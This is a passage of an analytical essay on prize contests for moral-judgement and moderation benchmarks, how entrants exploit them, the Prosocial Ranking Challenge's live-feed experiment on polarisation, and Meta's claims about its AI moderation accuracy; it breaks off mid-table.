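A designer with a finished benchmark can publish it and wait for researchers to try it, or she can offer money to whoever does best. A prize attracts more people, but it also gives them a reason to look for the cheapest way to win, and that depends on what the prize rewards. Contests on moral judgement have mostly rewarded proposals, predictions of human labels that the organisers keep hidden, or questions for a dataset. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge instead tried out ranking systems on live feeds.)

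### Prizes for proposals

In 2018 a small non-profit called EthicsNet ran the Guardians' Challenge, which offered $10,000 for ideas on how to build a dataset of considerate behaviour for machines to learn from. EthicsNet took its inspiration from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that had given machine vision researchers both training data and a shared benchmark. EthicsNet's modest goal was for machines to behave about as well as "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog".

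Judges marked each proposal out of 100 on a published scorecard, with 30 points for viability, 20 each for innovation, quality and implementation, and 10 for considering different cultures and stakeholders. A proposal could therefore score 90 without addressing whose idea of good behaviour the AI would learn. The contest's page lists 176 teams, but only about 20 had submitted anything three days before the deadline. Five entrants shared the prize money.

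Entrants could win the EthicsNet prize without building anything, and no dataset from EthicsNet seems to have come into general use. Research teams collected the examples for ETHICS and Delphi's training data themselves. A prize for proposals is a cheap way to gather ideas when nobody yet knows what to measure, but the judges can only assess whether a plan sounds workable. An organiser could reduce this problem by withholding half the money until the winner had collected a few hundred labelled examples.

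### The Jigsaw contests

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective API, has run several contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to predict hidden labels. In the first, in 2018, entrants built software to recognise threats, insults and other kinds of toxicity in comments by Wikipedia editors. More than 4,500 teams entered.

Jigsaw had to change the contest twice while it was running, according to a competitor's account, *Kaggle* (2018). Some of the test data turned out to be public already, so Jigsaw labelled a new test set and extended the contest by a month. Teams were also spending their time rescaling probabilities instead of improving their models, so Jigsaw replaced cross-entropy with AUC, which rescaling can't raise.

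The winning AUC was 0.9885, while a simple model that took little effort to build reached 0.9821. One team missed a gold medal by 0.0002, the equivalent of correctly ranking two more pairs of toxic and harmless comments out of 10,000. Differences this small matter little to a platform, especially since Gordon and colleagues later showed how far such scores fall when measured against individual raters' answers. The score also doesn't show whether the winner was better than a person, because a rater who answers yes or no doesn't produce the finely graded scores that help a model achieve a high AUC.

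For a later contest, which closed in January 2022, Jigsaw offered $50,000 and changed the task to scoring about 14,000 comments for severity. The organisers compared those scores with people's rankings of pairs of comments, according to San José State University's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. The contest's overview, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, acknowledges that majority votes discard information and argues that people find it much easier to pick the more toxic of two comments. But it adds that they often choose at random when neither is toxic. No model can reliably predict a random choice, so organisers need to report the contest score alongside a human benchmark, such as how often two people agree.

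In 2025 Jigsaw asked entrants to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a particular rule. Their code had to finish within 12 hours with no internet access, according to THEJOAI's *Jigsaw*, a contest listing. These limits stop entrants from passing the comments to a large commercial model or to hired people, but they also make the results a poor measure of what the best AI systems could do. Konishi (2025), whose slides describe the 15th-place entry, notes that most leading teams used small open language models such as Qwen.

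### Hateful Memes and a shortcut to superhuman accuracy

Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020 did have a human score. It offered $100,000 for software that could recognise memes whose picture and caption may each look harmless but are hateful together. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020) gives the milder example of the words "Look how many people love you" over a picture of an empty desert. To stop software from relying on the words or the picture alone, the researchers added harmless memes that paired the same words with another picture, or the same picture with other words.

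More than 3,300 people took part. The best official entry had an AUC of 0.845, and DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the organiser's results page, gives the top five's accuracy as 70% to 75%. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) reports human accuracy of 84.7%, though on an earlier test set. The winners seem to have been well short of human accuracy.

One entrant, Zhong (2020), reported an accuracy of 86.8% in *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech*. Many memes came in threes, in which one meme shared its picture with a second and its words with a third. Zhong's rule labelled the first meme hateful and the other two harmless, which was right about 98% of the time on the practice data. Such trios made up about 40% of the test. Zhong applied the rule to them and then trained the model on the resulting labels.

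The memes Facebook had added to prevent one shortcut created another. Zhong admits that the rules may not be practical in the real world, where hateful memes don't come with two harmless variants. Facebook's list of winners doesn't include this entry, but a contest that promised its prize to the first system to beat the human score might have had to award it the prize.

### Distilled human judgment

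The Jigsaw and Facebook contests bought labels for every test item and ended with a leaderboard. Distilled human judgment goes further by using the winning model to make real decisions. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays to mark but time for only 100. Several models mark all 1,000, and the model that comes closest to her marks on the 100 sets the marks for the other 900. The models' builders don't know which essays she has marked, so they have to take care over all of them.

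Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, suggested an earlier version of this idea for moderation. It combined Christiano's virtual moderation with a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, to let people bet on what moderators would decide. Moderators would look mainly at comments on which the software and the bettors disagreed.

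The method needs a fairly large, representative sample. If a model gives the teacher's grade 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 essays will typically be off by 4 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04). The teacher couldn't reliably distinguish it from a model that gives her grade 83% of the time.

### What happened in the Deep Funding pilot

Deep Funding applied the method to charity rather than moderation. It planned to divide $170,000 among about 4,300 open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. Between 50 and 70 jurors would compare projects in pairs and say how much more one mattered than the other. Model builders would compete for a $30,000 pool by predicting the jurors' answers. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* required them to publish a description of their method to qualify. Nobody knows what a project is really worth to Ethereum, so the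 organisers faced the same difficulty that a designer faces with contested posts.

The pilot ended up much smaller. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update from the organisers, reports 30 entries and about 700 comparisons of 45 projects. The winning model's weights became a list for dividing donations. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, the page for donating through that list, shows two gifts worth a few dollars each. The update also describes the next round as the first in which the method distributes money, so it is unclear whether the $170,000 ever reached the projects.

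The jurors' answers were also noisy. Two jurors who compared the same pair of core Ethereum projects chose the same one 63% of the time, according to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025). If jurors split in the same proportion on every pair, the split was about 75 to 25 (0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63), so even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen juror only about 75% of the time. Agreement rose to 89% for more varied projects. The 63% and 89% figures both come from fewer than 100 pairs.

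Asking jurors how much more one project mattered than another made the results worse. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the person who rebuilt the jurors' app, found that the typical juror called the better project five times as valuable as the other, while the answers taken together implied a ratio of 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, and that project received about a quarter of the funding in the reconciled results. A moderation contest could avoid this problem by asking only which post is worse.

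In the next round, worth $350,000, the app showed jurors an AI model's suggestions. For the part about each project's building blocks, it filled in the AI's weights and asked maintainers to correct them. This made judging easier, but some entrants then relied on the AI's output to make their predictions. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, reasoned that most jurors would change only a few numbers, so he based his predictions mainly on the AI's weights. For another entrant's model, the AI's ranking was by far the most useful input. A contest like this partly rewards predicting an AI model instead of people, which is the drift that Prewitt feared.

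The public leaderboard was also a poor guide, because it used only three projects and the organisers published the answers for all three about a week before the end. Anas copied them and got an error of almost zero. Another entrant's error fell from 0.36 to 0.08 after he studied the answers, though he thought his earlier model was cleaner and more likely to work elsewhere. Nobody could tell who was ahead until the final ranking, which hidden labels were supposed to decide.

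Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe another problem with ordinary contests in *Deep Funding*: an entrant can submit several different models and collect a prize for whichever one happens to fit. They prefer a betting market, where people lose money on bad predictions. That deters careless entries, but a participant warns in notes also called *Deep Funding* that entering a market early can matter more than having a good model. The participant also points out that nobody can check whether the final weights are good. In the pilot, the formula for combining comparisons gave one project 30% of the total, which jurors thought unreasonable.

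### Predicting Community Notes

The Deep Funding team also proposed a moderation contest in 2025. Entrants would predict which posts on X will receive a Community Note, and the organisers would check the predictions after two days. Notes take about five hours to appear on average. X could use the predictions to send the posts most likely to get a note to human reviewers first, which might cut the wait to 30 minutes.

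The answers wouldn't exist when entrants made their predictions, so nobody could leak them. But only about 10% of posts for which someone has requested a note receive one, so a program that always predicted "no note" would be about 90% accurate. Cross-entropy would be a better measure than accuracy, because it rewards a model for distinguishing a post with a 30% chance of getting a note from one with a 3% chance.

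Entrants could also influence the answers by writing notes themselves or organising people to rate them. X could influence the answers too if it acted on the predictions, since a post that gets faster attention is probably more likely to get a note. Entrants would be predicting the output of the Community Notes algorithm, which leaves many false posts without a note, so a model could win by learning that misleading posts about some subjects rarely get one.

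### Prizes for questions

Some organisers pay people to write test questions. Microsoft Research Asia's *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026) offered 200 or 500 yuan (roughly $30 or $70) for each accepted question about a realistic moral problem, submitted with an answer and a justification. It was open to academics from May to August 2026. AI models tried each question first, and experts then judged the originality, difficulty and reasoning of the ones the models failed.

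This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the first stage also selects for questions with mistaken answers. Suppose entrants send 1,000 questions, of which 900 have sound answers and 100 have bad ones, and the AI gives a sound answer 90% of the time. It will fail on 90 of the 900 good questions. It will also be marked as failing on about 90 of the other 100, because it disagrees with the entrant's bad answer. About half the questions that reach the experts will be ones the AI got right.

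The experts therefore have to do most of the judging, and on a moral question they may not agree about which answers are bad. An entrant with unusual views can get through the first stage, which uses models, more easily than one who has thought of a genuinely hard case. The dataset will also be biased against the models used in that stage, because it leaves out every question they got right. A different model could score higher just because nobody chose the questions to defeat it.

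### Rules for a moderation prize

Suppose the town with the bike lane offers a $20,000 prize for software that decides which posts to remove from its online forum. The town could use these rules.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Population | 500 adult residents, drawn at random, with no ties to any entrant |
| Question | "Should the forum remove this post?", with the whole thread shown |
| Hidden labels | 25 residents judge each of 1,000 test posts, so each resident judges 50 |
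| Scoring rule | One-rater score, announced before the contest opens |
| Threshold | Beat the majority vote of three residents by at least one point |
| Fresh posts | Entrants hand over finished software by the deadline, and the town runs it offline on posts written afterwards |
| Subgroup check | For each group named in advance, match its members at least as often as they match each other, both on all posts and on posts about the group |
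| Entries | One per team |

If the test posts had the same mix as the 100 invented posts used earlier to compare Systems X and Y, a program that removes nothing would score 59%, three residents would score 77.3%, and the best possible system would score 81%. An entrant would need 78.3% to win.

If the town let anyone volunteer as a rater, an entrant could sign up 50 friends and tell them how his software votes. If it chose the scoring rule after seeing the results, each team would argue for the measure that favored it. Without a minimum score, a system that scored 60% could win the prize against weak competitors, despite being barely better than doing nothing.

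Entrants can work out hidden labels if a leaderboard keeps reporting scores on them. An entrant can submit "keep" for every post, then change one answer and see whether the score goes up or down. That reveals which side most raters took on that post. A thousand such submissions would reveal all the majority labels. Daily limits slow this down, but *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) warns that some contestants may register extra accounts to get round them. With 30 accounts and ten submissions a day from each, an entrant could make the thousand submissions in less than four days. The town should therefore base any public leaderboard on separate posts.

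An entrant who could see the test posts before the deadline could win without the leaderboard or any software by paying five people to judge all 1,000 posts. At 30 seconds per judgement and $20 an hour, this would take about 42 hours and cost about $830. The five people's majority vote would score 78.6%, enough to win $20,000. Testing finished software offline on later posts prevents this. It also makes tricks like Zhong's less useful, as long as the town samples real posts rather than writing its own matching sets.

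Each team may submit only one entry, because a team with many entries could reach the threshold by luck. Suppose chance typically moves a score by 0.4 of a point. If a team submits 100 different systems, each truly no better than three residents, the luckiest will probably score about one point better than it should and have a good chance of reaching the threshold.

The subgroup check is the easiest rule to get wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test posts are about a group that makes up 10% of the town. Everyone in the group would remove them, and 40% of other residents would too, so 46% of the town would remove them. A system therefore gets the highest one-rater score by keeping all 50.

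A check that covered only the group's average over all 1,000 posts would miss that the system disagrees with every member of the group on all 50 posts about them. On those 50 posts, the system scores 0% and the members score 100%. If the system agrees with a member on 81% of the other 950 posts, and two members agree with each other on 73%, the system still passes, because its overall figure is 77.0% and the members' is 74.4%.

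Removing those posts would lower the entrant's main score by only 0.4 of a point, so a good system could still reach the threshold. But usually only two or three of the 25 raters per post will belong to the group, so the town would need to recruit more members of the group to judge these posts. Their labels should count in the check but not in the main score.

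## Testing new rankings on live feeds

A benchmark scores a system on how well it matches people's judgements of posts. A platform can instead measure how a ranking affects users, by giving some of them the new ranking, leaving others with the old one, and later comparing the two groups. This doesn't require anyone to judge whether an insult about bike lanes belongs above a library notice. If users with the new ranking become less hostile to people they disagree with, the ranking has done well, even if raters would have disliked its choice of posts.

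Testing a new ranking on a live feed is closer to a game of Go, where opinions about single moves don't affect the result. But a game takes an afternoon, while a live test can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so no AI system can practise by running many of them. Someone also has to choose which effect on people counts as success.

### A contest that ended in an experiment

In January 2024, researchers based at the University of California, Berkeley, offered $60,000 in prizes for programs that reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. In their call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024), they promised up to ten finalists $1,000 each and a month to make their programs fast and secure enough for real users. Finalists who succeeded would share another $50,000, and the organisers would test up to five of the programs.

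Most of the money therefore went to working software, regardless of its later effects on people. The organisers could hardly have based payment on measured effects, since testing one program would cost about $50,000 and take months. Instead, academic judges chose the programs by asking whether a plausible theory predicted an effect large enough to detect, whether the change was desirable, and whether the software worked.

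The judges picked eight finalists from 21 entries, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge newsletter. One finalist planned to show a warning discouraging people from scrolling further when it had run out of good posts, but that idea didn't reach the experiment. The organisers had told entrants that their changes mustn't make people want to leave the study, which probably ruled out some of the more drastic ways to improve a feed.

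Three of the five rankers in the experiment came from the contest, and the organisers chose the other two. Those two used the Perspective API, whose owner, Jigsaw, helped to pay for testing them.

### What the five rankers did

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe the rankers and the results.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Judgement it relied on |
|---|---|---|
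| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts and comments higher | Perspective classifiers trained on people's ratings of comments |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults, threats and outrage lower | More classifiers of the same kind |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | GPT-4o's ratings, with cut-offs that the team set after labelling posts by hand |
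| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties | GPT-4o-mini's guesses about an average Democrat and an average Republican |
| Add News | Added news on subjects the user already saw, up to 15% of the feed | Two organisations' reliability ratings of news outlets |

Despite the word "bridging" in their names, the two Perspective rankers score posts only on how they read, not on whether both sides approve of them. Uprank Bridging averages six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team dropped a seventh, nuance, after finding that it mostly measured the length of a comment. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average, then subtracts half the average of the scores for manipulative rhetoric, such as fearmongering, and half the average of the toxicity scores.

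Suppose a resident posts that her mother tripped on the new kerb and that the councillors are brain-dead parasites. The post averages 0.30 for the six good qualities and scores 0.40 for manipulative rhetoric and 0.80 for toxicity. Uprank Bridging scores it 0.30 and ranks it above a library notice that scores 0.10. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic scores it 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.30 and ranks it below the notice.

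Diverse Approval comes closer to true bridging. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging each party's average supporter would find a post, and a post qualified if both ratings were at least 3. When several posts qualified, the ranker favoured those with the higher minimum of the two ratings. But no actual Democrats or Republicans rated the posts, and the team didn't systematically check the model's predictions against real people's answers.

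Challenging Stereotypes looked for posts such as one saying that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also used each person's survey answers to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse.

When an experiment measures outcomes, every ranker still has to judge posts to decide what to show. Four of these five relied on a model of human judgement to do this. The experiment tests whether using those judgements to rank posts benefits people.

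### How the experiment worked

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent roughly the first 50 posts to the researchers' server, which returned the altered feed after half a second. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

Participants were randomly assigned, two sevenths to the control group and one seventh to each ranker. If they had chosen their own feeds, those who picked a calmer one would probably have been calmer already. Everyone started with their normal feed for at least two weeks, and the researchers then compared how much each group changed. For example, if hostility fell by 2 points in the treated group and 0.5 in the control group, they would attribute a 1.5-point drop to the rankers.

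About 255,000 people started the screening questions and 17,095 installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. The paper lists 2,729 people in the control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 for each ranker. These total 9,709 because they include about 320 people who kept the extension for a week but didn't complete the first survey. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and the team thinks it more or less exhausted the market research industry's supply of suitable people for a few weeks.

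The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The Perspective rankers started in early September and the other three in October. By the last survey, in the week before the January inauguration, people had used a new ranking for three to four months.

Only 3,739 people answered that survey, though 53% of the sample answered either it or the one before the election. Losing people makes the results less precise, but it biases the comparison only if the groups lose different kinds of people. Treated participants were 0.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to complete a later survey, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Excluding people who removed the extension in the first week doesn't bias the comparison either, because nobody's feed had changed by then. However, a ranker might drive away people who enjoy political fights while the normal feed drives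 away equally many who hate them, and the researchers' checks could miss that.

### What changed

The main result concerns affective polarisation, or hostility between political camps rather than disagreement about policy. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. On average, they felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party's voters than towards the other party's.

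Together, the five rankers narrowed that gap by about 1.5 points. They lowered an index combining the warmth and friendship questions by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. About half the drop in the index came from people feeling warmer towards the other party and half from feeling cooler towards their own, though neither change was statistically significant by itself.

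The next table gives each ranker's effects. Polarisation and reported experience are in standard deviations, and times are in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
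| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

In the experience questions, people reported whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. The experiences they reported got slightly worse, mostly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Both added posts to the feed from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow.

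The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. General trust in other people rose by about 1.7 points out of 100. Users of Add News, which was meant to make people better informed, did slightly worse than the control group on a quiz about recent headlines, though the difference could easily be chance.

With the new rankings, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says nobody knows why. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the summary's title. He guesses that X had promoted so much infuriating content that its users found the new rankings a relief.

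The combined time figures are also a little odd. To two decimal places, they are the same as the figures for the two Perspective rankers analysed together, even though Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X. Perhaps the statistical model found few control users to match with the three rankers that started later. A plain average of the five effects on X is +0.13 minutes, less than half the reported +0.32. The researchers preregistered total time across the three platforms as a main outcome. They estimate that it fell by about 11 seconds a day, or 2%, which is not statistically significant.

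### Why nobody won

"Add News" reduced polarisation most, by 0.044 standard deviations, compared with 0.042 for "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic". A prize for the best result would have depended on this difference of 0.002, but each figure had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.017.

Even the gap between the best and worst rankers, Add News and Diverse Approval, may be due to chance. The gap is 0.033, with a standard error of roughly 0.02, and it would have to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. The organisers had planned for about 1,500 people per ranker, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* said would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The estimated effects were all less than half that size. An experiment like this would need about 30 times as many people to tell apart two rankers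 whose true effects differ by 0.01.

That is why the researchers had planned to pool the rankers for their main result. Pooling compares everyone who got a new ranking with everyone who didn't, which cuts the standard error to 0.012. It tests the broader question of whether rankings designed by informed researchers reduce polarisation on average, but it doesn't show which design to use.

The experiment can't cleanly separate the five rankers into two that worked and three that didn't. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas, counts Uprank Bridging as a single null result and suggests that promoting civil posts may not be enough without also demoting hostile ones. That could be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Uprank Bridging's result is compatible with anything from a slightly harmful effect to a reduction of about 0.05, which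 would be larger than the estimated effect of any ranker. The two significant estimates probably overstate the true effects a little, because in a noisy test the estimates that reach significance tend to be ones that chance has inflated.

### A stronger effect on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower change on 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperating with the other party. The researchers' browser extension treated posts with at least four of these features as polarising.

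In one experiment the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, and in another it added more of them. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days, and then the extension changed the treated groups' feeds for seven days. People who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale of 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Each figure only just reached significance, but the effect is harder to dismiss as luck because it went both ways. While people were reading, anger and sadness also fell with fewer polarising posts and rose with more, but these differences did not appear in a survey after the experiment. The researchers detected no change in time spent, likes or reposts.

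Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 points as similar to this 2.11, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. If half of that change came from people cooling towards their own side, as in the index, the comparable figure is about 0.7.

A smaller effect isn't surprising. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and their participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge averaged under ten minutes a day on all three platforms combined, in the browser where the extension worked. Among the half or so who hadn't used X in that browser before the rankings changed, polarisation fell by only 0.015, which was not significant.

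### Meta's null results

Experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 election found no such effect. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the trial in which people given chronological feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. Three months of these feeds did not significantly change their polarisation or political knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. Reducing the share of posts the treated group saw from politically like-minded sources, from about 54% to 36%, had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation either.

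Piccardi and colleagues' conclusions may be compatible with the Meta studies, although Science Media Centre Spain reported a contradiction. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect less than a quarter as large. An effect that small could have gone undetected on Facebook in 2020.

The Meta experiments also differed in what they changed from the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which varied how hostile the posts in people's feeds were. A chronological feed showed Facebook users less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and the effects of those changes may have cancelled out. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less content from like-minded sources, but a feed with that change can still be full of insults.

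*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that, during the chronological-feed study, Facebook made emergency changes to its normal algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the normal one. This criticism is mainly about misinformation, but it applies to any experiment on a live platform, where the company can change the control group's feed at any time. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold if the algorithm changes again.

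### Does such a small effect matter?

Stray and colleagues argue that a 1.5-point change matters. The gap in warmth between the parties in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so a 1.5-point reduction reverses about two and a half years of growth. Other ways of reducing polarisation, such as a conversation or a short video, have an average effect of 5.4 points, but the effect tends to fade and each person has to take part. A platform can change its ranking for everyone at once and keep the change in place.

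They also expect a platform to get a bigger effect than they did. The extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media. Less polarised users may also share less polarising material, which would help their friends too. And politicians and journalists might start to write more calmly, which is the effect Ovadya and Thorburn hope for from bridging. Milli and colleagues make a related point about the chronological-feed study, which couldn't measure how a ranking changes what people choose to post. Some of the team behind the extension are now building feeds for the social network Bluesky, where they won't need one.

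There are good reasons for doubt, though. The 1.5 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the plausible range runs from about zero to 3 points, equivalent to zero to five years of polarisation. The index result is significant at the 5% level, but the index was one of ten main outcomes that Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, had registered before the rankings changed. If none of ten unrelated outcomes had moved, at least one would still look significant about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Stray and colleagues don't describe a correction for this. A standard correction would require a result that chance produces less than 0.5% of the time. The fall in polarisation would fail that test, while the decline in people's experience would pass it.

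That correction is arguably too strict, since four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation and nobody chose the outcome after seeing the results. All five estimates are also in the same direction. But they share one control group, so if its members happened to become slightly more hostile for unrelated reasons, every ranker would appear to reduce polarisation.

The hoped-for wider effects remain untested. Writers might respond to a new ranking by becoming more considerate, or they might learn to add a touching personal story to the same attacks. Feeds have also changed since the experiment, which did not move photos or videos without text. Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) cites Meta figures showing that only 17% of time on Facebook is spent on content from friends and accounts people follow. Most of the rest is spent on recommended videos.

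The result seems real enough to justify a trial by a platform, which could include phones and far more people, but it is too uncertain for anyone to promise that new rankings would make the country less divided.

### Choosing what to improve

Less polarisation isn't always better. If one of the town's parties proposed to stop a minority from voting, members of that minority would have good reason to dislike it, yet a ranker that made them like it more would score better. A ranker could also score well by making people lose faith in a party that deserves their support, because the index counts that the same as liking opponents more.

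The way a ranking calms a town can also be objectionable. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic marks posts down for moral outrage. If a wheelchair user posts angrily that the new lane has cut off her route to the shops, the town might become calmer because fewer people read her complaint.

Stray and colleagues say they chose their outcomes with the aim of making conflict constructive, not eliminating it. They measured polarisation, empathy and support for political violence, but only polarisation changed. They acknowledge that some scholars have found little evidence that affective polarisation leads to support for violence or for breaking democratic norms. Polarisation may therefore be a poor proxy for violence.

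With more than one outcome, the designer has to decide how much each is worth. Taking the estimates at face value, Add News did best on polarisation and worst on experience. Suppose a platform scores each ranker by its reduction in polarisation minus *w* times its harm to experience:

Add News: 0.044 − 0.068*w*

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic: 0.042 − 0.016*w*

"Add News" wins only if *w* is below about 0.04, meaning that experience counts for less than a twenty-fifth as much as polarisation. At any higher weight, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" wins. An experiment can estimate the other numbers in these formulas, but not *w*.

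In live tests, as in benchmarks, averages can hide a loss for one group. The experiment found no overall effect on news knowledge. But among participants who weren't Democrats, the new rankings lowered quiz scores by 0.147 standard deviations, several times the size of the drop in polarisation. Democrats' scores rose slightly. The researchers tested many subgroups, so the lower scores may be due to chance.

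## Checking whether a high score means good moderation

Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that in its latest tests, its language models made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes this statement alongside complaints from Meta's own staff.

To assess the claim, an outsider would need to know:

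- who decided what counted as a mistake
- which posts the test used
- which languages they were in
- how the test treated contested items

Meta has partly answered the first question. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before launching it. If the 13% comes from tests like these, a mistake is probably a decision that senior staff would not have made, and the target is the written policy as they interpret it. That is a reasonable target for enforcing rules. But the page doesn't explain how Meta chose the posts or give results by language.

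Contested posts probably end up with a single label that counts as correct. When Meta checks a sample of its removals, two people may judge the same post, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). If Meta tests its models in the same way, a model that agrees with the outvoted reviewer is marked wrong, even though that reviewer is experienced.

Models can also make fewer mistakes on average while doing worse in one language. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes on English posts and 100 on Amharic ones, while a model makes 720 and 150. The model makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, but 50% more on Amharic posts. Results can likewise be worse for some kinds of violation than the average suggests. Meta (2026) reported in March that its models made over 60% fewer mistakes than its review teams on adult sexual solicitation. If that was still true in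 the later tests, the improvement on everything else must have averaged less than 13%.

Even a real improvement in moderation accuracy may not reduce the number of people whose posts Meta wrongly removes. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If the models find 10% more violations and the share of removals that are wrong falls by 13%, the models will wrongly remove about 85 posts. If Meta then has them check 20% more posts of the same kind, the number rises to about 102. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) also says that more removals lead to more wrongful removals unless accuracy improves.

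### What staff and users report

Employees told the Guardian that the models often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. Some teams have half their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. An insider quoted in The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report made a similar complaint and added that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta planned for language models to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of 2026.

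Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes the harm a moderation mistake can do. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

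Meta replied that its older tools, not the new models, had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. It also says that people can appeal, and that a person makes the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Hanson's ban came in the same month as Meta's assurance about who makes the final decision, so it doesn't show whether Meta has done what it said.

Staff and reporters hear mainly about decisions that went wrong, so their accounts can't show how common mistakes are and don't refute the 13% figure. The complaints about appeals are a separate matter, because the figure comes from comparing decisions on posts and doesn't measure whether someone can get a wrong decision reversed.

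### How rare violations change a score

Meta's published error rate is much lower as a share of all content than as a share of removals. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in one quarter of 2025, though even 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of Facebook removals were correct at the end of June 2026, so roughly one in eleven was wrong.

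Because most posts are harmless, even a classifier with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and a system catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 posts it would produce these results:

| | Break the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
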